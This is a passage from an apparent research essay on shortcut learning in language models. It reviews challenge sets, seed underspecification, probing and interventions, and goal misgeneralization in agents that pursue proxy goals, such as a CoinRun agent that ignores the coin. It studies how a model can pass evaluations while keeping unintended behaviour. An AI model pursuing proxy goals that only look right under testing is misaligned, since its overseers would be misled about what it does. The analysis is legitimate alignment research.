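An early example comes from SQuAD, a dataset of about 108,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) suspected that models were looking for a sentence that shared words with the question. They gave each paragraph an extra sentence that looked relevant but did not answer the question. A model correctly answered John Elway when asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. After they added a sentence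 about a quarterback called Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean.

They then retrained one model, BiDAF, on a mix of ordinary SQuAD examples and examples with added sentences. The scores are F1, which here measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Test | Ordinary training | Training with added sentences |
|---|---|---|
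| SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Misleading sentence at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Misleading sentence at the start, with different fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The third row suggests that the model had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers it had seen in training, such as "Jeff Dean". Someone who saw only the first two rows might conclude instead that it had learned to recognise irrelevant sentences. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) found a similar drop, of more than 30%, and reported that training on more varied misleading sentences made models more robust.

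In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) trained a model briefly on a few examples from a challenge set it had failed, then tested it again to find out why it had failed. If the model now does well on both the challenge set and the original test, its first training set probably lacked examples of that kind. If it still fails the challenge set, the model itself may be unable to handle such examples.

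One of their challenge sets adds the words "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, to mislead models that treat negation as a sign of contradiction. With just 100 examples, the NLI model ESIM closed more than 90% of the gap between its scores on this set and on MNLI. With the same number, it closed the whole gap on a numerical reasoning set, although its accuracy on MNLI fell. ESIM is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could score over 80% on the numerical set. For example, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral.

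Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, looked more closely at what a model learns from this kind of training. They generated pairs such as "My marriage lasted more than 7 years" and "My marriage lasted more than 2 years", and trained BERT on up to 100,000 of them. BERT eventually scored close to 100% on new pairs of the same kind, so under the inoculation test the fault would lie with the original training data and not the model.

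But when the training pairs contained only numbers from 30 to 49, BERT did well only on new pairs in that range. On numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299, it stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples, and more examples no longer seemed to help. The researchers think it had mostly memorised which of two numbers was larger. That would have been feasible, because there are only 400 ordered pairs of numbers from 30 to 49, and 20,000 examples would cover each about 50 times on average.

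Training on a challenge set does sometimes teach the intended skill. In the same study, BERT learned that "I baked him a cake" entails "I baked a cake for him". The skill carried over to verbs absent from the training examples, but less well from simple sentences to complex ones. The researchers could not have distinguished the success with verbs from the failure with numbers by the challenge score alone. In both cases, they had to change one aspect of the test and hold the rest constant.

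Researchers can also overfit a challenge set without training on it, by designing methods around it. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) examined VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. Almost all the published methods evaluated on VQA-CP were designed to do well on its test set. The paper calls this an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

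### Equal scores, different models

A second problem is that two models can have the same test score and behave differently elsewhere, even if developers trained them the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Small arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, then determine which of these models the developers get. The seed is a number that fixes the random steps in training, such as the order of the examples.

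They illustrate the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and *D*, the average number of days a person stays infected. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/*D*, so early case counts reveal only this difference. If almost everyone is susceptible at first, the largest share of the population infected at one time is

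peak = 1 − (1 + ln *R*) / *R*, where *R* = β*D*

With invented numbers, two versions of the epidemic might look like this:

| β (per day) | *D* (days) | Early growth rate (per day) | Peak share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 5% |

Both versions fit the early data equally well, and more data from the same period would not help a forecaster choose between them. The forecaster would need later data or outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay ill.

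D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a model needs a shortcut to get the best test score. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions before photographing them, and a classifier trained on these photographs gains accuracy by using the marks. Every training run should then learn to rely on them. When a procedure is underspecified, some runs may learn a flaw that others don't.

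BERT shows both patterns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of it on MNLI. All the copies started from the same pretrained model, and they differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classification layer. Their MNLI accuracies were almost identical, from 83.6% to 84.8%. On HANS pairs where the lexical overlap rule fails, they ranged from 5% to 55%. The results for each type of pair in that category were as follows:

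| Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
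| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Every copy failed on the passive sentences in the last row, so this flaw seems to come from the training data or the architecture. In the other rows, the result depended heavily on chance. The original HANS paper reported that BERT got every subject-object swap wrong, but another run of the same procedure might have got two-thirds of them right.

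D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment to the pretraining stage. They pretrained BERT-Large five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times on MNLI. The 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI, but their MNLI scores barely predicted which would do better on HANS. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. HANS results also varied systematically with the pretraining seed.

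Even the choice of training script can change a model's score on a challenge set. In *Generalization in NLI* (2021), BERT-Base scored about 84% on MNLI with either of two scripts, but averaged 54% on HANS with one and 69% with the other.

These results make it hard to generalise from one copy of a model to others, so a developer who retrains the model with a new seed needs to test it again. Even the best of many copies may score poorly. The best of McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies got only 55% of the lexical overlap pairs right, where guessing would get 50%.

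Larger models may be more consistent across random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of language models that differed only in seed. The models diverged early in training. The larger ones later became more similar, but the smaller ones never did. However, models that make similar predictions on ordinary text can still behave differently on unusual inputs, which have little effect on the average similarity.

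More recent language models can still differ by seed after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) taught ten versions of Pythia-410M, which differed only in their pretraining seed, the same facts about invented people, cities and countries. On questions that required combining two of these facts, their accuracy ranged from 30% to 54%. Pythia-410M is tiny by current standards, and today's best models could vary less between seeds.

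*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that image classifiers' accuracy on familiar data strongly predicted their accuracy on shifted data, with some exceptions. The models it compared had different architectures, training times and amounts of training data. Among models that vary this much, a good one can beat a poor one on both kinds of data, even if accuracy on familiar data can't be used to tell which of two equally accurate models will do better on shifted data. The BERT copies differed by about one percentage point on MNLI, which left little variation from which to predict their challenge-set scores.

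### When the test shares the shortcut

Researchers often test a model on another dataset for the same task instead of building a challenge set for each shortcut. They assume that a model using a quirk of one dataset will do badly on another. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption for question answering in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*. They took ten models trained on SQuAD, including five of the most downloaded, and ranked them in two ways.

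The first ranking used accuracy on five datasets from other sources, and the second used reliance on five shortcuts that earlier papers had documented. One shortcut is to choose the first name in the paragraph when a question begins with "Who". The other four use the length of the answer, its distance from words that also appear in the question, and two kinds of word overlap. For each shortcut, the researchers split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not, and measured how much accuracy fell from the first group to the second. Each model's average drop across the five shortcuts was between 3.6% and 7.2%.

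They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if they disagree on every pair. They also trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset in turn and measured how much it relied on the shortcuts known from SQuAD.

| Dataset | Agreement between accuracy and low shortcut reliance (τ) | Average drop after training on this dataset |
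|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (ordinary test) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

(The paper also gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, but its scores for the individual models yield the figures above.)

Scores on NaturalQuestions were nearly useless for finding the models that relied least on these shortcuts. Leaving out ties, the NaturalQuestions ranking agreed with the shortcut ranking on 24 pairs of models and disagreed on 20. The ranking from SQuAD's ordinary test, which comes from the same source as the training data, agreed on 37 and disagreed on 6.

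A version of T5 ranked first on both NaturalQuestions and NewsQA. Štefánik and colleagues say that choosing a model this way could mean 23% more average reliance on shortcuts. Their individual results suggest a slightly larger difference of 29%, since T5's average drop was 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for the best model, though that is only about one percentage point. NewsQA also shows that a test can rank models well overall even when the model it ranks first is not the best one.

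The comparison may favour SQuAD's ordinary test, because the researchers measured shortcut reliance on the same validation questions. They measured only five known shortcuts, so a model that ranked well could depend on another one. Even so, the results show that a test built from a different data source is not automatically better at detecting shortcuts.

One reason is that datasets can share shortcuts. As the last column shows, models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD itself. Using a shortcut that works in both the training and test data raises the test score.

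Suppose that model X answers 95% of questions correctly where a shortcut works and 50% where it fails, while model Y answers 80% correctly in both cases. If the shortcut works on a share *s* of the test questions, then

X's accuracy = 0.95*s* + 0.50(1 − *s*)

If *s* is 90%, X scores 90.5%, which is higher than Y's score, although X relies on the shortcut and Y does not. If *s* is 50%, X scores 72.5%, which is lower than Y's score. X scores higher than Y whenever the shortcut works on more than two-thirds of the questions, whether or not those questions come from a new source.

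*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) shows that a model can fail when the test data do not share the shortcut. In one collection of Urdu news, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. A model trained on this collection did well on held-out articles from it. In a second collection, real and fake articles both averaged more than 150 words, and the model labelled 99.7% of the articles fake, although about half were real.

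Shared shortcuts do not explain all of Štefánik and colleagues' results. TriviaQA was one of the worst datasets to train on but the best for ranking models, while NaturalQuestions was much better for training but the worst for ranking. The researchers suggest that unusual formatting in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions may make those tests measure how well a model handles the format. Developers therefore can't judge a test only by whether training on its data would teach a model shortcuts.

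### The case for challenge sets

Challenge sets have often refuted claims about what models understand. When Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to SQuAD passages, the average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. They had not looked at twelve of these models while developing the test, so they had not tailored it to them. The best system at the time scored 84.7 on the original SQuAD and people scored 91.2, so observers might have concluded that machines had nearly mastered reading comprehension.

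People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but often because of ordinary mistakes. When people went wrong only after the change, they took their answer from the added sentence 27% of the time, compared with 97% for the four models studied most closely. The test therefore exposed a specific weakness in the models that people mostly did not share.

No number of passes can prove a general claim such as "this model understands which sentence answers the question", though one clear failure can disprove it. Passes on several different tests can still make other explanations less likely. In the earlier example, where 80% of models with a proxy goal pass a test, one pass raised the probability of the intended objective only to about 56%. Five passes would raise it to about 75% if such a model's results on the five tests were independent. If all five tests share the same blind spot, so that any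 model that passes one passes them all, the probability stays at about 56%.

There is some evidence that existing challenge sets measure different things. Among D'Amour and colleagues' 100 models, HANS scores had a rank correlation of no more than about 0.2 with scores on any other NLI challenge set, including one that also targets word overlap. A developer who ran only HANS would have learned little about how the same models handle negation or spelling errors. The strongest correlations were mostly between two versions of the same test.

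Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) also argue for using several tests in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo 2 families, with up to 32 billion parameters, on small samples from SNLI or MNLI and tested each on seven other datasets. Every model did poorly on at least one. OPT 30B, trained on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

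They also checked whether, after controlling for accuracy on the training task, higher scores on one dataset went with higher scores on another. For the same two datasets, the correlation could be positive in one model and negative in another, so there may be no small, fixed set of tests that can stand in for the rest.

But low correlations do not prove that a set of tests covers every important shortcut. They show that models' differences on one test do not match their differences on another, and a flaw shared by every model produces no differences. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' copies failed on passive sentences. If HANS had not included any passive sentences, scores on the remaining tests could still have varied independently, and none of them would have revealed the problem.

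## Can a model pass the test and still carry the shortcut inside?

According to Premise 3, models that got clean results on challenge sets still relied on the shortcut internally. Accuracy can't be used to test this, because it depends only on which label got the higher score. Suppose that on a HANS pair, the meaning of the sentences adds −3 to a model's score for entailment and word overlap adds +2. The total is −1, so the model correctly answers "non-entailment". The model could get every such pair right even though overlap pushed each answer the wrong way, and then fail on longer sentences where the evidence from meaning was weaker. One way to look for this is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading the input and giving an answer.

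### Reading a shortcut from the activations

Researchers usually look for a shortcut inside a model by probing. They freeze the trained model, run examples through it and save the activations. They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of each example from the activations alone. For word overlap, the property might be whether every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations must contain information about overlap or something closely correlated with it.

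Accuracy is a crude measure of how easy the information is to read, since one probe may need a hundred examples to reach the same accuracy that another reaches after ten thousand. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a measure in 2020 that takes this into account. Imagine a sender transmitting the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. With *N* examples and *K* equally likely labels, guessing uniformly costs *N* log₂ *K* bits. A probe can lower the cost. The sender transmits a first block of labels at full price, and both sides train the same probe on it. They use the probe's predictions to encode the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. Then:

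compression = code length under uniform guessing / code length with the probe

In an invented example with 1,000 examples and two labels, uniform guessing costs 1,000 bits. Suppose that within each block the probe gives every correct label the same probability:

| Block | Probability, model A | Bits, model A | Probability, model B | Bits, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 labels | 50% | 100 | 50% | 100 |
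| Next 300 | 80% | 97 | 60% | 221 |
| Last 600 | 95% | 44 | 95% | 44 |
| Total | | 241 | | 365 |
| Compression | | 4.1 | | 2.7 |

Both probes end up equally good, but the probe on model A needs fewer examples, so the property is more extractable from model A. A compression of 1 would mean that the probe did not shorten the encoding of the labels.

### Better scores, more readable shortcuts

Michael Mendelson and Yonatan Belinkov used this measure in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* to check whether debiasing removes shortcuts from inside BERT. They trained ordinary and debiased models on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER. They probed for negation on all three datasets, using a list of 27 words such as "not" and "nobody". On the two NLI datasets, they also probed for overlap between the premise and hypothesis, and for hypotheses that are a subsequence of the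 premise.

Their debiased models all used a weak learner, but combined it with the main model in different ways. Some used product of experts. Others used confidence regularization, which trains the main model to copy another model's predictions after making them less certain on suspect examples. The rest used debiased focal loss. If *b* is the weak learner's probability for the correct label and *d* is the main model's, the loss for one example is

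loss = −(1 − *b*)^γ log *d*

With γ = 1, this is the same as Utama and colleagues' example reweighting. A larger γ reduces the weight of easy examples more. With γ = 2, the value used for most of these models, an example with *b* = 0.95 keeps only 0.25% of its weight, while one with *b* = 0.05 keeps about 90%.

The table shows some of the results for overlap on MNLI. The last column gives accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs that target the lexical overlap rule.

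| BERT model | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | not tested |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4% | not tested |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT weak learner | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Confidence regularization, weak learner trained on little data | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT weak learner | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

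All eight debiased models did better on these HANS pairs than the ordinary model, and the probe extracted overlap more easily from all eight. Overlap became even easier to extract when Mendelson and Belinkov raised γ from 1 to 4. The change seems fairly specific to shortcuts, because when they also probed for nine general properties of sentences, such as tense and length, the debiased models' averages mostly stayed close to the ordinary model's.

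The pattern has exceptions. On SNLI, two debiased models improved on HANS although overlap became less extractable. Compression fell from 4.6 to 4.2 in one and 4.1 in the other, while their HANS scores rose from 48.4% to 62.0% and 55.7%, respectively. For negation on MNLI, extractability rose in every debiased model, but some did no better than the ordinary model on a test set of examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Across these models, the correlation between extractability and improvement was −0.26.

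The other six combinations of dataset and cue had positive correlations, from 0.29 to 0.76. But each covers only six to eight models, and none of the seven correlations is statistically significant on its own at the 5% level. The comparison between debiased and ordinary models is more convincing than the claim that better debiasing makes a shortcut more readable.

On the challenge set, the best model still got a quarter of the overlap pairs wrong, and no model got more than 58% of the subsequence pairs right. The scores cover only the non-entailed half of HANS, so a model that had reversed the shortcut, treating overlap as a sign of non-entailment, would also do well.

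### A method that made shortcuts harder to read

A model's challenge-set score can rise without the shortcut becoming more readable. In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT with an extra loss that acts directly on the activations. The loss pulls together examples with the same label but different shortcut features, and pushes apart examples with the same shortcut features but different labels. For example, it might move an entailed pair with high overlap closer to an entailed pair with little overlap, and away from a non-entailed pair with high overlap. A TinyBERT weak learner helps choose the examples.

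| Training method | Compression, overlap | Compression, negation | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 3.29 | 2.44 | 61.2% | 84.2% |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 2.47 | 67.3% | 81.6% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.34 | 2.70 | 64.9% | 84.2% |
| Lyu and colleagues' method | 2.79 | 1.88 | 68.3% | 84.2% |

The researchers got similar results on SNLI and FEVER. Their model and the product-of-experts model had nearly the same HANS score, yet overlap was much harder to read from the researchers' model. The HANS scores alone could not have shown this difference. But their method did not erase the shortcut, since a probe could still detect overlap with 85% accuracy, compared with 89% for ordinary BERT.

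### Readable but unused

That a probe can read a feature from a model would support premise 3 only if models tended to use the features probes can read, and there is good evidence that they often don't. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) selected the MNLI pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help a model label these pairs, because it never varied. They trained a model on the selected pairs, then probed it for tense using other sentences. The probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.9% when they probed a model trained on the same number of ordinary MNLI pairs.

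Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, the two figures fell to about 63% and 64%, so some information about tense remained even though the task gave the model no reason to learn it. In an artificial task, they labelled pairs of strings by whether both began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. These networks were older and smaller than BERT, but the results show that a probe can detect a property that isn't useful for the model's task.

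A model might also represent a shortcut in order to correct for it. Suppose *m* is the evidence from meaning, +1 for entailed pairs and −1 for the rest, and *o* is 2 when the words overlap and 0 otherwise. An early layer computes *u* = *m* + *o*. Another part of the model stores *o* separately, and the output is *u* − *o*, where a positive number means entailment.

| Pair | *m* | *o* | *u* | Output | Output with the stored *o* set to zero |
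|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, entailed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Overlap, not entailed | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 (wrong) |
| No overlap, entailed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No overlap, not entailed | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A probe could read *o* perfectly from this model, although overlap has no effect on its answers. Setting the stored copy of *o* to zero would bring the shortcut back, because the model uses that copy to cancel overlap out. An auditor who saw the output change might wrongly conclude that the model relied on overlap. The auditor could distinguish the two cases by checking whether the change makes the model better or worse on examples where the shortcut fails.

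Debiasing could plausibly produce such a model, because many of the pairs it emphasises have high overlap but no entailment, and recognising overlap helps a model treat these pairs differently. Mendelson and Belinkov write that greater extractability is not necessarily bad.

### Removing a property and watching the output

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a test of use. They train a linear probe for a property and then delete the direction it reads. If **w** is that direction and **h** is an activation vector, the new vector is

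**h**′ = **h** − ((**w** · **h**) / (**w** · **w**)) **w**

The probe now gives the same output for every example. Other directions may still encode the property, so the researchers train a new probe and repeat the process until no new probe does much better than guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the model on the altered activations and check whether it does worse at its task.

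Deleting anything from the model may do damage, so the experiment included two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions, to see whether removing the chosen ones had a larger effect. The second gave the model back the correct value of the property and retrained its final part, to see whether that repaired the damage.

They applied this to BERT's prediction of words, in a version where BERT can see the word it has to name:

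| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy before | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt predictions. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, removing the information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by slightly under one point.

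The test depends heavily on how researchers remove the property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the experiment with two more precise methods. Mean projection deletes the direction between the average activation of each class and that of all the others. LEACE comes with a proof that it removes all linear information about the property. The results for the grammatical role of each word were as follows:

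| Removal method | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probing (original method) | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

The original method left the model barely working, and random deletions did even more harm, so this run gave no evidence that BERT used grammatical roles. The newer methods suggest that BERT did use them, but much less than a fall from 94% to 9% would imply. All three methods leave nonlinear information in place, so a model could keep using a property that no linear probe can find.

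Neither study removed a dataset shortcut from a debiased model, which is what a test of premise 3 would require.

### The intended feature can also sit unused

A model can also contain the intended feature and hardly use it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network to tell landbirds from waterbirds in images where the background always matched the type of bird. On a test set that also included mismatched backgrounds, its accuracy was only 38.4% in the worst group, the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its worst-group accuracy was 94%. The network had learned what the birds looked like, but the background usually outweighed this.

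To fix this, they kept every layer except the last and trained a new last layer on a small set in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. In the table, Waterbirds is a version of the bird dataset where the background matches the bird in 95% of training images, and CivilComments contains toxic and harmless comments.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Overall, before | Overall, after |
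|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| MNLI (BERT) | negation | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (BERT) | mention of an identity group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

This experiment separates extractability from reliance more sharply than any probe could. The activations feeding into the last layer were identical before and after retraining, so a probe on them would have measured the same compression for negation both times, even though the model's behaviour had changed. Retraining the last layer on the original data would presumably bring the shortcut back.

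The method requires someone to know what the shortcut is, so that they can build the balanced set. When training images stacked an easy shortcut on top of a much harder object and the two always matched, the network did not learn the harder feature well enough for a new last layer to use it. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst-performing groups but leaves models susceptible to spurious correlations.

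Language models show similar gaps. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that their hidden states can encode which of two things causes the other while their yes-or-no answers fail to express it. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), amplifying a few parts of Gemma 3 1B that help it track grammatical structure raised its accuracy on HANS slightly, from 52.3% to 54.9%, which suggests the model had some grammatical information it was not fully using.

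### Causal tests inside language models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) report the most direct test of a shortcut inside a language model in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They planted one actor's name in a few positive film reviews and another's in a few negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. Although the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training data, inserting the actor from the negative reviews into positive ones, or the reverse, lowered accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points.

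To find the cause, the researchers ran the model on a review with the "bad" actor, replaced the activation of one component at a time with its value for a neutral name, and measured how far the scores for the two labels moved. A few attention heads, which move information between words, had the largest direct effect. These heads used a signal that earlier layers had attached to the name, and pushed the answer towards a label. Copying this pathway's activations from a review with the "bad" actor into the same review with a neutral name reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews.

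Switching off the heads cut the average effect of the misleading names from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point. This is evidence that the model relied on the shortcut, because intervening on the shortcut's pathway changed the answers in the expected direction. But the model had already failed the simple test of swapping the names, so the shortcut wasn't hidden. After the repair, the model did much better on that test, although its earlier layers were unchanged and probably still carried the signal. The repaired model is closer to a case where the shortcut remains readable but is mostly unused.

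Eshuijs and colleagues note that other kinds of shortcut may work differently, and that later attention heads sometimes compensate for earlier ones that researchers switch off. A shortcut spread over thousands of weak stylistic cues might not depend on a small set of heads.

An intervention can also mislead when it pushes a model into an unnatural state. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is more active when a question concerns something the model does not know about. Earlier researchers had shown that turning the feature up strongly makes the model decline to answer. Che and Li asked what happens at the values the feature takes on ordinary inputs. They copied its value from a question about an unknown entity into a matching question about a known one, and calculated

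share reproduced = change in behaviour after copying / natural difference between the two questions

If a model declined 70% of questions about unknown entities and 10% about known ones, and copying the feature raised the 10% to 16%, the feature would account for 6 points of the 60-point gap, a share of 0.1. The real feature's share was small, and the model declined much more often only when the researchers pushed the feature beyond its natural range. Strong steering had shown that the feature could control the behaviour, but not that the model normally used it to do so.

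The reverse test, removing the feature from the question about the unknown entity, can miss real use, because deleting one component may change nothing if others carry the same information. Che and Li therefore also disrupt the model at an earlier layer, restore only the feature, and measure how much of the behaviour returns. By these tests, a set of 147 features in the small model Pythia-70M did play a large part in making verbs agree with their subjects, so the tests can detect real use.

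Probes for larger concepts face the same problem. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the internal features that produce a probe's score in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and found that they largely do not overlap with the features that drive the models' output.

### How much of premise 3 survives?

Supporting premise 3 requires intervening on a shortcut inside a model that has passed a challenge set, and none of these studies did that. Mendelson and Belinkov studied models with better challenge-set scores but did not intervene in them, while Eshuijs and colleagues intervened in a model that was failing.

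The evidence supports the narrower claim that a better score on a challenge set does not show that training has removed the shortcut from the model. With several common methods, the shortcut becomes easier to read from the model. Whether the model still relies on it is unknown, so premise 3 is the weakest of the three. A readable shortcut could matter if developers trained the model further, since last-layer retraining can change behaviour substantially while the features stay the same. But that is a risk for later versions, and it does not show that the tested version was still using the shortcut.

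Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing tools, using LEACE to erase overlap from the final activations of the debiased BERT that scored 75.3%. They would then compare the effect on both halves of HANS with the effect of erasing random directions. To avoid erasing information about entailment, they would have to fit the erasure on pairs in which overlap and the label are unrelated. If accuracy rose on the non-entailed half and fell on the entailed half, the model had still been treating overlap as a sign of entailment, as premise 3 claims. The opposite result would mean that it had been treating overlap as a sign of non-entailment. If neither half changed, the model either was ignoring overlap or had already cancelled out its effect.

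## How far does the comparison with goals hold?

Most of the models discussed so far label one input at a time, so a shortcut makes them give wrong answers but does not lead them to pursue anything. To extend the comparison to goals, we need evidence that training can also produce proxy goals. The clearest evidence comes from agents in simple games, where researchers can set the reward exactly and then move objects around to see what an agent is pursuing.

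### The agent that ran past the coin

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not just memorise a route. The researchers then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agent still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

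They also trained agents on a mix of levels, some with the coin placed at random. When just 2% of the training levels had random coins, the agent missed the coin much less often at test time, and higher percentages helped further. Even the agent that had only seen coins at the far right missed fewer of them than an agent unable to see coins would have, so the coins had some influence on its behavior.

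The agent's behaviour fits at least two proxies, "move right" and "go to the wall". To find out which it had learned, Langosco and colleagues separately examined the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, whose estimates of future reward guide the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic still gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall, but the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned different proxies, so an auditor who examined only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

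Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ. The path might come from an agent pursuing some reward function *R*, or from a "device" *d* that follows a fixed rule. With η as the prior probability of each possibility:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when a system earns little reward in a new environment but its behaviour, on average, fits a model of a goal-directed agent better than a model of a device without goals. In a small grid world, they calculated a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent. The probability was only about 7% for the path of a policy that had memorised its moves and then got stuck. They acknowledge that these calculations quickly become intractable in larger environments.

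### Following the wrong partner

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that applies to any learning system. The model is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour there fits a different goal that was also consistent with its behaviour in training. A model counts as capable of a task if a little extra tuning would make it do the task well. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

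One of Shah and colleagues' examples uses an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it did not know at the start. In training, it sometimes had a partner that visited them in the correct order, and it learned to follow. Shah and colleagues then paired it with a partner that always went in a wrong order. The agent kept following and moved skilfully around obstacles, despite receiving repeated penalties that were included in its inputs.

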